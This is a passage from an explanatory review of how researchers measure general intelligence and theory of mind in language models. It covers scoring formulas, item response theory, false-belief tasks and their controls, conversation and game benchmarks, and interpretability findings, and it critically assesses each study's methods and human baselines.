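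They applied the formula to Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychological experiments. Centaur scored 1 for quantitative knowledge, reasoning and language, and 0 for visual processing and sensorimotor ability. Its cognitive average was 0.75, so its generality was about 0.37. If all five domains had counted equally, its generality would have been 0.6.

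Da Pelo and colleagues justify giving sensorimotor ability half the weight by the importance of the body in human cognition. This is a reason to include sensorimotor ability, but it doesn't explain why it should count as much as the other four domains together. Generality makes up a quarter of Centaur's overall plausibility score. When the researchers changed other weights by 30%, that overall score ranged from 0.32 to 0.51, around a starting value of 0.42, but they did not vary the half given to sensorimotor ability.

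Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills, so a system with perfect cognitive abilities and no body could score 100% on their scale. The same system could score only 0.5 for generality under LAPITHS. LAPITHS serves a different purpose, since Da Pelo and colleagues want to know whether a model can help explain human thought. But anyone who quotes either number as a measure of general intelligence is also taking a position on whether hand-eye coordination is part of it.

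### Estimating ability from individual questions

All these formulas start from a score on each dimension, which is usually the share of questions answered correctly. That share depends on how hard the questions were. Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, tries to separate the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the questions. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability of a correct answer:

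P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73% for a question with a discrimination of 1 and 88% for a question with a discrimination of 2. If ability is one unit below, the chances are 27% and 12%.

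Researchers estimate abilities, difficulties and discriminations by giving many questions to many test-takers and finding the values that best account for the answers. They can then give more credit for hard questions than for easy ones and spot bad questions, such as those with discrimination close to zero, which strong test-takers fail as often as weak ones do. Burnell and colleagues suggest this method as a possible improvement on simply combining the results of the tasks within each faculty.

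The method works well for people partly because human populations change slowly. Researchers usually set zero at the average ability of the group tested, so a system's estimated ability can change when stronger systems join the group. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* that AI progress quickly makes such estimates outdated. Factor analysis has the same problem. In a 2025 preprint of this work, they cite two analyses of language models, only months apart, that found different factors.

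A second drawback is that most versions of item response theory cannot predict how a system will do on a new question. The formula needs the question's difficulty, which researchers can estimate only after enough test-takers have answered it.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues deal with both problems by rating each question for the abilities it requires before any system answers it. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and mind modelling, which includes theory of mind, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is, which helps to detect contamination, and how long a competent person would take to answer it. In the preprint's example, a false-belief task might rate 4 for mind modelling and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

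They applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o because paying people to do it would have been very expensive. To check its ratings, they had five people rate a sample of the questions and reach a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. This suggests that people would find the ratings sensible, though GPT-4o's ratings and people's could reflect the same mistake about what makes a question hard.

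They ran 15 language models on the questions. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher than that scale's demand, so that a failure probably reflected that demand. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the estimated ability would still be 4.3. Unlike an estimate from item response theory, the ability estimate also would not change if the comparison included more models.

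Such profiles can explain results that seem to conflict. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning, GSM8K, and 13.3% on another, OlymMATH Hard. Its ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question requires only level 2 in the first and level 1 in the second, while OlymMATH Hard often requires level 4 or even 5. The same abilities account for both results, so there is no need to decide whether the model "can reason".

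The more demanding test was whether the ratings could predict success on individual questions. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They scored the predictor by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model had answered correctly than to one it had not. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would a benchmark average, because it assigns every question the same chance.

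The predictor scored 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped much further on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something general about difficulty. The simpler predictor also took only four seconds to train for each system, compared with 300 hours for the language model. At 0.75, however, it still put one pair in four in the wrong order, which is not reliable enough for tasks where a single failure would be serious.

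The approach has other limits. The battery contains few good questions at level 5 or above, so estimates for the strongest models depend partly on the assumed shape of the curve. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which newer systems have since overtaken. Zhou and colleagues tested only language models with text, which leaves out robotics and most of spatial perception. The profiles don't include a human sample, so they can't show on their own whether an ability of 4.3 is above or below the human average.

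Theory of mind is also thinly covered. Models trained to reason step by step did clearly better on mind modelling than other models, which surprised Zhou and colleagues, but they urge caution because the result is based on only around 300 questions.

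## Theory of mind tested with stories and questions

Psychologists have developed dozens of tests of theory of mind since the term appeared in 1978. Many consist of a short story and a question, so researchers can give them to a language model almost unchanged. Leading models have passed the best-known tests since 2023. Researchers disagree about what these results mean, and newer tests have exposed mistakes that few people would make.

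### A false-belief task and its controls

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find out when children begin to understand other people's beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, put that age between four and six. In an "unexpected transfer" task, someone moves an object while another character is away. In an "unexpected contents" task, a character sees a container with a misleading label.

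The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models this transfer story. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. John comes home, not knowing what has happened. Where will he look for the cat? The right answer is the basket.

Someone could get this right without considering John's beliefs, for example by naming the place where the cat started, so researchers add control stories. In a true-belief control, John is right about where the cat is, either because he watches Mark move it or because Mark moves something else, such as a hat. In a reversed story, the box and the basket swap roles. The table shows how five simple strategies would do.

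| Strategy | Cat moved to box, John away | Cat moved to box, John watching | Hat moved to box, John away | Cat moved from box to basket, John away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer* | *Basket* | *Box* | *Basket* | *Box* |
| Name the place where the cat started | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Name the place where the cat is now | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Name the last place mentioned | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
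| Assume that John is mistaken | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Always say "basket" | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Three of these strategies pass the false-belief story but fail when John watches the move. False-belief tasks are known to be vulnerable to one of them, assuming that the character is mistaken, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024).

The hat story helps to explain failures. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of control to check whether a model was just repeating the last location in the story. True-belief stories also test basic comprehension. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them as a baseline because a model that fails them may not have followed the plot.

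The reversed story is needed because a model might default to "basket" whenever the answer is unclear, perhaps because cats often sleep in baskets. A model that answered "box" only when John plainly saw the cat go into the box would still get the other three stories right.

### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's alterations

In February 2023 Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well on false-belief tasks as nine-year-olds. The version of the study published in 2024 used a much stricter test. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, each with eight scenarios: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve a task. Someone guessing between two answers for each scenario would solve a task about once in 256 attempts.

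Kosinski tested eleven models. The older ones solved no tasks, two OpenAI models from November 2022 and March 2023 solved 20%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%. GPT-4's score matched that of six-year-olds, but the children's results came from tests in earlier studies, so they were not a proper human baseline.

The all-or-nothing scoring may also make the progress look more sudden than it was. If a model's errors on the eight scenarios were independent, a model that solved 20% of tasks would get about 82% of scenarios right, and one that solved 75% would get about 96% right.

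*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed small details in two of Kosinski's original stories. One was the story of John's cat. In the other, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. For the original story, GPT-3.5 had correctly completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate". After each change below, the character should no longer hold the false belief, but GPT-3.5 still gave the old answer a high probability.

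| Change to the story | Probability of the old, now wrong, answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled and labelled the bag herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
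| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a good average. If a machine gets 100 simple multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply, even though its average is above 99%.

This is a good argument against taking GPT-3.5's earlier success at face value, but less convincing as proof that the model had no theory of mind, because people make some of the same mistakes. Strachan and colleagues gave similarly altered stories to 757 people, who also failed on half of the alterations.

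Some of the failures may also have had little to do with beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story step by step and concluded that models often missed the commonsense point that someone who sees a transparent container can tell what is in it. According to Keller and Eisenmann, stating this explicitly fixed many of the errors. Missing this point can't explain the mistake about Mark, though, because he put the cat in the box himself, and working out where he thinks it is requires no knowledge of transparent materials.

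GPT-3.5's answers could also depend on meaningless details. Ullman first reported that the transparent bag led the model to say Sam loves eating chocolate, but later traced this answer to an extra space in the text. With normal spacing, the model favoured popcorn.

Kosinski's later controls dealt with some of these problems but cannot exclude every alternative explanation. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends further controls for associative learning, like the ones researchers use with animals.

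### Hints, irony and faux pas

Theory of mind involves more than tracking where people think objects are. Strachan and colleagues compared two OpenAI models and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with people on five kinds of test, with about 50 people per test. People and models made almost no mistakes on false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people at understanding irony, hints, and stories involving behaviour such as lying and misdirection. It did no worse on newly written items than on published ones, which makes memorised answers a less likely explanation.

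GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. The OpenAI models usually replied that the story did not give enough information, which is strictly true. They answered that the speaker knew in only two of their 349 responses. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right.

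LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three models overall, scored higher than both people and GPT-4 on the original faux pas test. But the expected answer to the key question was always that the speaker did not know, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get full marks. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions in which the remark was neutral or implied that the speaker did know. People and GPT-4 changed their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish neutral remarks from those that implied knowledge, so it was making less use of the story than GPT-4 despite its higher original score.

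### Beliefs about beliefs

People also reason about what one person thinks about another's thoughts. Psychologists count the mental states in such a chain and call the number its order. "I think that you believe that she knows" has three, so it is third-order. The story of John's cat is second-order by this count, because the person answering thinks about what John believes. Some researchers don't count the person answering and call the same story first-order.

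Street and colleagues tested models up to the sixth order in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026). They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. The factual statements were similarly complex, to check that people and models could follow the stories and the grammar. Google's LaMDA answered "true" to everything and scored 50%, because half of the statements were true.

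The researchers collected answers from 29,259 people in the UK, each of whom judged one statement. These are the percentages correct on the statements about mental states:

| Order | People | GPT-4 | Google's Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Third | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| Fourth | 82 | 73 | 79 |
| Fifth | 98 | 82 | 77 |
| Sixth | 82 | 93 | 71 |
| All | 90 | 89 | 84 |

GPT-4 did about as well as people overall. It led by six answers out of 56 at the sixth order, a result that attracted attention but is not statistically significant. People's lead at the fifth order is statistically significant. Street and colleagues used only 14 different statements for each order, presenting each in four ways. A few confusing statements could therefore have lowered people's fourth-order score, which may be why they did much better at the fifth order. The researchers looked for such a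 flaw but found none.

"Adult level" was also a higher standard than it sounds. The researchers scored people as correct on a statement if most of those who judged it were right. The majority's answer is usually more accurate than a typical member's, so GPT-4 may well have outperformed the average participant.

Fine-tuning, or further training after the initial training on text, seems to have helped a great deal. PaLM, which is the same size as Flan-PaLM but was not fine-tuned, scored only 59%. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) finds across several studies that size, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt all affect performance.

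### Keeping track of who knows what

A written story can leave the reader little to work out, for example by saying that Carlos did not see someone move the apple. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) instead uses 256 conversations in which characters leave and come back. In one, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever.

The model reads the whole conversation and then answers several questions about the same piece of information. These include what breed Kailey would think the dog is, who knows the correct answer to the question about the breed, and, once the model has been told the breed, who else knows it. The formats include multiple choice, lists of names, and yes or no. The strictest measure that allows a comparison with people excludes free-form questions and gives a model credit only if it answers every other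 question in a set correctly. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023, while people scored 87.5%.

Other researchers had compared GPT-4's theory of mind to that of six-year-olds or adults, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero because it fell short of human scores on FANToM and ToMBench, another set of theory-of-mind questions. To earn the two available points, a system must score at least as well as people did, which means 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench. GPT-4 was far below people on FANToM and, according to Keller and Eisenmann, about ten percentage points below them on ToMBench. It could miss these thresholds and still pass many short-story tests. The name GPT-4 also covers several versions, and Kim and colleagues found large differences between two of them.

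In June 2026 a researcher reran FANToM on newer models, using 174 of its 870 question sets and keeping the original mix of question types and conversation lengths. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the strict measure, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored above 60%. The models were much better at choosing between two statements of a character's belief than at listing everyone who knew a given piece of information, while people did about equally well on both.

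The improvement since 2023 is large, but comparing 67.4% with 12.3% probably overstates it. One version of GPT-4 had already reached 26.6% when Kim and colleagues prompted it to think step by step, as many newer models do by default. A much smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, reached 53.7% after training on other FANToM conversations. Some of the apparent progress may also come from a change in grading. The original test used text matching and a measure of sentence similarity, which can misjudge free-form answers. The rerun used another language model, GPT-5.4-nano, which can also make mistakes.

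The gap between models and people is also uncertain. The human score comes from 11 student volunteers, who got 28 of 32 sets right. With so few sets, the true figure could plausibly be between about 72% and 95%. The volunteers also had fewer questions to answer per set, because Kim and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions, which they considered redundant for people. Models had to get those right as well. GPT-5.5 is probably still behind people on this test, though perhaps by less than the measured 20 points.

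One of the two main kinds of error the models made in the rerun was failing to track who had been present. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 still treated Nathaniel as knowing about it, because Josue had told the group.

At other times the models were too cautious. In another conversation, Tatianna describes how she used her own difficulties to help others, and Jada replies while Cash is there. GPT-5.5 judged the evidence of what Cash had learned not explicit enough, although he had heard the exchange. This error resembles GPT-4's reluctance to say that Lisa did not know about the curtains. Errors like this led models to leave people off lists of who knew something, whereas the more common mistake in 2023 was to include people who did not know.

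Some answers were marked wrong because the test was faulty. In one conversation, Collin explains a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina does not know about the tradition. One model gave an answer that is at least as reasonable, that Collin believes she does know because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. One faulty question is enough to make a model fail a whole set, so such questions can lower the strict score considerably, and a perfect score may not be desirable.

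Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full two points, but it is hard to see how GPT-5 could have reached 87.5% on the measure where a newer model scored 67.4% in the rerun. They do not specify which FANToM measure they mean, and GPT-5 might have passed on an easier one, such as accuracy on individual questions.

### Where models still fail

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of abilities, using 46 types of test and 8,513 four-option multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. The benchmark was given to 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Llama-2 models got roughly half of the questions right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max got more than 80%. On the types of test that earlier benchmarks had used, models averaged 90% or more on a large share of the questions, which leaves little room to distinguish the best models.

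Models did well on emotions, desires and non-literal language, mostly scoring between 80% and 95%. They did worst on perception, which includes working out what someone else can see. The median score there was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so something was systematically leading the models to wrong answers. The human annotators had agreed on the answers to all of these questions.

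However, the perception result may rest on few distinct problems. One of the tests involves imagining a scene from another person's position. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to write most of the benchmark's stories, but it could not produce usable new examples for this test. They instead swapped different objects into five existing examples, so a model that misunderstood one layout would get many items wrong.

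GPT-5.1 also had trouble linking seeing to knowing. It scored 96% on stories about hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know Task, which is about whether a person's view of something gives them knowledge of it. Children usually master this before they understand hidden emotions. GPT-3.5 also misjudged what a person would know from the information available to them when it read about the transparent bag, as did Claude Opus 4.8 when it lost track of Nathaniel's absence.

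Tong and colleagues suggest that models have a "simulated" theory of mind based on patterns in language. The reversed order of difficulty shows that models did not learn these skills the way children do, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot reason about minds. Writers often describe hidden feelings but rarely say that someone who looked in a box knows what is in it, so a model trained mainly on text could be weak at the simpler task because its training data contains few examples.

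The scores may also underestimate what the models can do, because the researchers told them to answer with only a letter, without reasoning first. GPT-5.1 may have had an advantage, since the researchers revised or discarded items on which its answers differed from the annotators'. The annotators' agreement shows that the questions were clear, but it is not a human baseline, because nobody gave the finished test to a separate sample of people.

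There seem to be no published scores on FANToM or CogToM for models released since September 2026. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (November 2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland examined how older models solve false-belief tasks internally.

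## Theory of mind tested in action and inside the model

A person who expects a friend to arrive late will usually act on that belief, for example by leaving home later. Psychologists therefore rarely check whether people who can predict someone's behaviour can also use the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that researchers cannot assume language models can do both. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. A story followed by questions tests only literal theory of mind.

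The simplest test Riemer and colleagues used is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays the same move 100 times in a row. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. They measured each model's regret, which is how many points per round, on average, it scored below the best possible play. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best play is always paper, and choosing at random gives a regret of 1.

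Meta's LLaMA-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been about 0.05. Its actual regret was 0.97, about what it would have got by choosing at random. When Riemer and colleagues told a newer model, LLaMA-3 70B, what the opponent was about to play, it still did worse than a simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds.

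A model can also act well despite often mispredicting its opponent. A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted the opponent's moves correctly just 64% of the time when asked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of inconsistency a "knowing-doing gap".

Low regret is not clear evidence of theory of mind either, because the simple program did well without representing anyone's beliefs. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define theory of mind by the problem it solves, whatever the method. But a player has little to work out about an opponent that never changes its move. When the opponent's moves depended on earlier play, the reasoning model's regret in rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.91.

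### Games against opponents that adapt

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used more demanding opponents. It compared 251 people with 2,099 "agents" in two games. The agents were copies of four models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Copies of one model with the same prompt behave almost identically, so the large number of agents makes each model's average precise but adds little variety.

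In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns more by shirking if the employer does not inspect, and more by working if the employer does. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for what the employee would expect it to do. Each game lasted 150 rounds.

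One round shows how the depth of a player's reasoning can change the decision. Let P be the employee's estimate of the chance that the employer will not inspect. In the equations Sohail and colleagues use, the value of working compared with shirking is:

value of working = 50 − 100 × P

The employee should therefore work when P is below 0.5 and shirk when it is above 0.5. Suppose P is 0.5, the employee works, and the employer inspects.

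A player with first-order beliefs considers only what the employer did. Inspecting counts as 0 and not inspecting as 1, and the player moves P part of the way towards the observed value. With a learning rate of 0.3:

P = 0.5 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.35

The value of working is now 15, so this player works again.

A player with second-order beliefs also considers what the employer has just learned about the employee. According to the equations, an employer who is equally likely to inspect or not must have put the chance of work at 0.2. Seeing the employee work (which counts as 1) should therefore come as a surprise and make the employer less inclined to inspect. If the player gives this surprise a weight of 0.25:

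P = 0.35 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.55

The value of working is now −5, so this player shirks. With a weight of only 0.1, P would be 0.43 and the player would keep working.

The table gives the average payoff per round. The last column shows the results when Sohail and colleagues asked the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

| | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
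| People | about 27 | – |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |

GPT-5 did about as well as people. With the ordinary prompt, the other three models earned far less. DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked in at least 95% of rounds, which made them easy to catch. Asking for a prediction helped all three and brought GPT-4.1 level with people. GPT-5 was not asked for one because it already reasons before it answers.

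Sohail and colleagues then looked for the strategy that best explained each group's choices. Second-order reasoning fitted best for people, for GPT-5, and for GPT-4.1 and Gemini when they made predictions first. This is only weak evidence about how the models chose, because a strategy can fit poorly and still fit better than the alternatives. Gemini predicted the employer's choice less accurately than a coin toss, which is odd for a second-order reasoner. Simple learning from rewards fitted DeepSeek best with the ordinary prompt, but a simulated player using that strategy worked in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek worked in about 1%.

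In rock-paper-scissors, each opponent reasoned to a fixed depth. A level-0 opponent follows the frequencies of its own past moves. A level-1 opponent assumes the player does this and picks the counter-move, and a level-2 opponent expects a level-1 player. The best approach is to reason exactly one level deeper than the opponent. People played 40 rounds against each of the three opponents, while each agent faced only one.

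GPT-5 outscored people at every level, and only GPT-5 scored higher as opponents became more sophisticated. People's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell steeply. DeepSeek scored lower than people overall, even when it made predictions first. The fitted strategies suggest that GPT-5 usually reasoned one level deeper than its opponent, while people did so reliably only against the simplest opponent.

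The conditions favoured the models, though. Each model saw a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, whereas people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three or four seconds. GPT-5's lead may therefore come as much from these advantages as from a better understanding of its opponents.

### Arranging what others believe

People also use theory of mind to influence what others believe. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do this without talking to anyone. A model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. One solution is to bring them both into the break room, send Liam out and then move Ava. Harder tasks involved beliefs about beliefs, or up to three goals at once.

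Slater and colleagues gave 600 tasks to six models and to 40 people, with each person attempting 15. For every task, they also wrote a matching story in which the goal had already come about, and they asked the models questions about it. A model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| | Answered the questions | Brought about the beliefs |
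|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

The top four models were about equally good at answering the questions, with GPT-5 slightly behind. In action, GPT-5 was far ahead, and it was the only model to outperform people. Its answers were also a poor guide to which tasks it could carry out. It succeeded in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks presented in that form.

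However, these tasks require planning as well as theory of mind. A model has to meet several conditions at once, and moving Ava to satisfy one can spoil another. Sonnet 4.5 may have understood what Liam would believe but failed to find a suitable sequence of moves. The tasks were easier than real life in one respect, because the characters always went where the model sent them.

The human baseline is rough. Only one person attempted each task, using a drag-and-drop display instead of text, and Slater and colleagues excluded people who failed either of two simple practice tasks. People's success varied less than GPT-5's across settings such as a hotel and a military base, which suggests that people relied less on the details of the story than GPT-5 did.

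### Recognising one's own ignorance

In all these tests, the model has to reason about someone else. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) also tested whether models could recognise what they themselves did not know. The model plays a game with one teammate and two opponents in a room where characters come and go and objects move between containers. At the end of each scenario, one player has to name what is in a container and earns a point for a correct answer. Before that, the model can tell another player something or ask for information, losing half a point in either case, or it can pass without losing anything.

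If the teammate has to answer and missed a swap, the model should tell them. If the teammate already has the right answer in mind, the model should pass. If the model has to answer but left the room while others stayed, it should ask its teammate, because the contents may have changed.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without reasoning first, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Newer ones reached human level when the task depended on other players' knowledge, but none did notably better than chance when it depended on the model's own knowledge. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

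Two control experiments help to explain the failures without reasoning. The table gives average results for some of the more capable models.

| | Acting on the story | Acting on a list of who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Does the teammate have a true or false belief? | 64% | 97% |
| Does the player know the answer? | 53% | 92% |

The models did well once they had the list, so they must have understood the rules. They could also put a teammate's false belief into words 99.7% of the time. Yet they often paid to tell a teammate something the teammate already believed. Riemer and colleagues described the same gap in much older models. The models were worse at putting their own ignorance into words, scoring only 62%.

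This last result probably isn't about self-knowledge in the usual sense. The "you" in the game is a character in a text, and the models were never in a room. They failed to apply the same rules to that character as to everyone else. That is a weakness, but a model could have it and still be good at judging which facts it had learned in training. The human baseline was only ten people from online groups interested in AI alignment, and Ackerman used it mainly to check that the tasks were clear.

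### A stricter definition

Acting successfully still doesn't show how a system reached its decision. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) say that a system has a theory of mind only if it has a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. The model need not resemble the human one, but it should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically and work equally well when only surface details change. Its predictions of actions from mental states should also be consistent with its inferences of mental states from actions.

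In the first task, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside either one, but he has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. He should open the box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes. Across all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, GPT-4o's predictions came closest to those of a rule-based model of human reasoning that accounted for beliefs, desires and effort.

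Muchovej and colleagues then set the same problem at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. The earlier film corresponds to the box and the later one to the basket, so every case in one task has a counterpart in the other. If GPT-4o had applied a single theory to both tasks, its predictions should have correlated at close to 1, but the correlation was 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

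GPT-4o's answers were also not reliably consistent within a single task. If it infers from Jason's choice that he believes the box holds oranges, it should predict the same choice when given that belief, but it often did not.

These results count against a general theory of mind in GPT-4o, but the two tasks may be less alike than their logic suggests. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so a sensible person might predict different choices. Muchovej and colleagues used a rule-based model of human reasoning instead of a sample of people, so we don't know how close to 1 people's own correlations would be. They also tested only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and leave open whether later models would do better.

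In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) ask models to list everyone's beliefs. In their example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but also list Bob as believing that Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob did not see the move, so he has no reason to believe that. Asking only where Bob will look would not reveal this mistake.

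They applied this approach to 895 stories from ToMBench, with a reference list of 22,343 beliefs. Models first had to extract the relevant beliefs from each story. The best F1 score was 61.6%. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the listed beliefs and adds few others. Models then had to label beliefs, for example as true or false and as private or shared. The best model got 86% of the labels right. Models often struggled to work out who had access to which information, as GPT-5.1 did on the See-Know Task.

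The problem is probably smaller than the low extraction score suggests. A story can imply many beliefs about beliefs, and two careful readers might list different ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and Bawatneh and colleagues chose it after comparing candidate models with human annotations of only 21 stories. A model could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with Claude about which beliefs to list.

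### What happens inside a model

Researchers can also investigate what lies behind a right answer by studying models whose internal workings are open to inspection. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used 41 such models to investigate how much of people's false-belief reasoning could come from patterns in language. They gave each model 192 short passages ending in a phrase such as "John believes the book is in the" and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two possible locations.

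Whether John had seen the book move reliably affected the probabilities of only 14 of the 41 models. The average model favoured the right location in 56.4% of passages and the best model in 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. No model's probabilities fully accounted for how strongly people's answers depended on what John had seen.

Patterns in language did seem sufficient to explain a subtler effect, that people are more likely to attribute a false belief when the passage ends with what John "thinks" than when it ends with where he looks. The models showed the same bias, and the size of the human effect was well within the models' range.

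The shortfall on the main effect does not prove that models cannot learn to reason about beliefs from text alone. The models tested were fairly small, and accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models trained on text might close the gap, though other differences in their training would make the result harder to interpret.

Trott and colleagues looked only at what the models predicted, while Sahin and colleagues intervened on the parts that produce the predictions, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba. They focused on its 1,920 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice sees the move in one version but not in the other. Sahin and colleagues copied the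 output of a single head from one version into the other and measured how much the model's answer shifted.

Sahin and colleagues found two largely separate groups of heads. One group, in the middle-to-late layers, signals whether Alice's belief still matches the world. A later group then retrieves the old or the new location. When the researchers altered the mismatch signal, the later heads shifted their attention from one location to the other.

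The mismatch heads did the same job in tasks that had nothing to do with minds. In one task, the model had to say what a photograph showed after the truck in it had moved. Another used Python, where a copy of a list keeps its old values when the original changes, but a second name for the same list gives the new values. When Sahin and colleagues ignored negative effects, the pattern of heads involved in the belief task correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.90 with the pattern for code.

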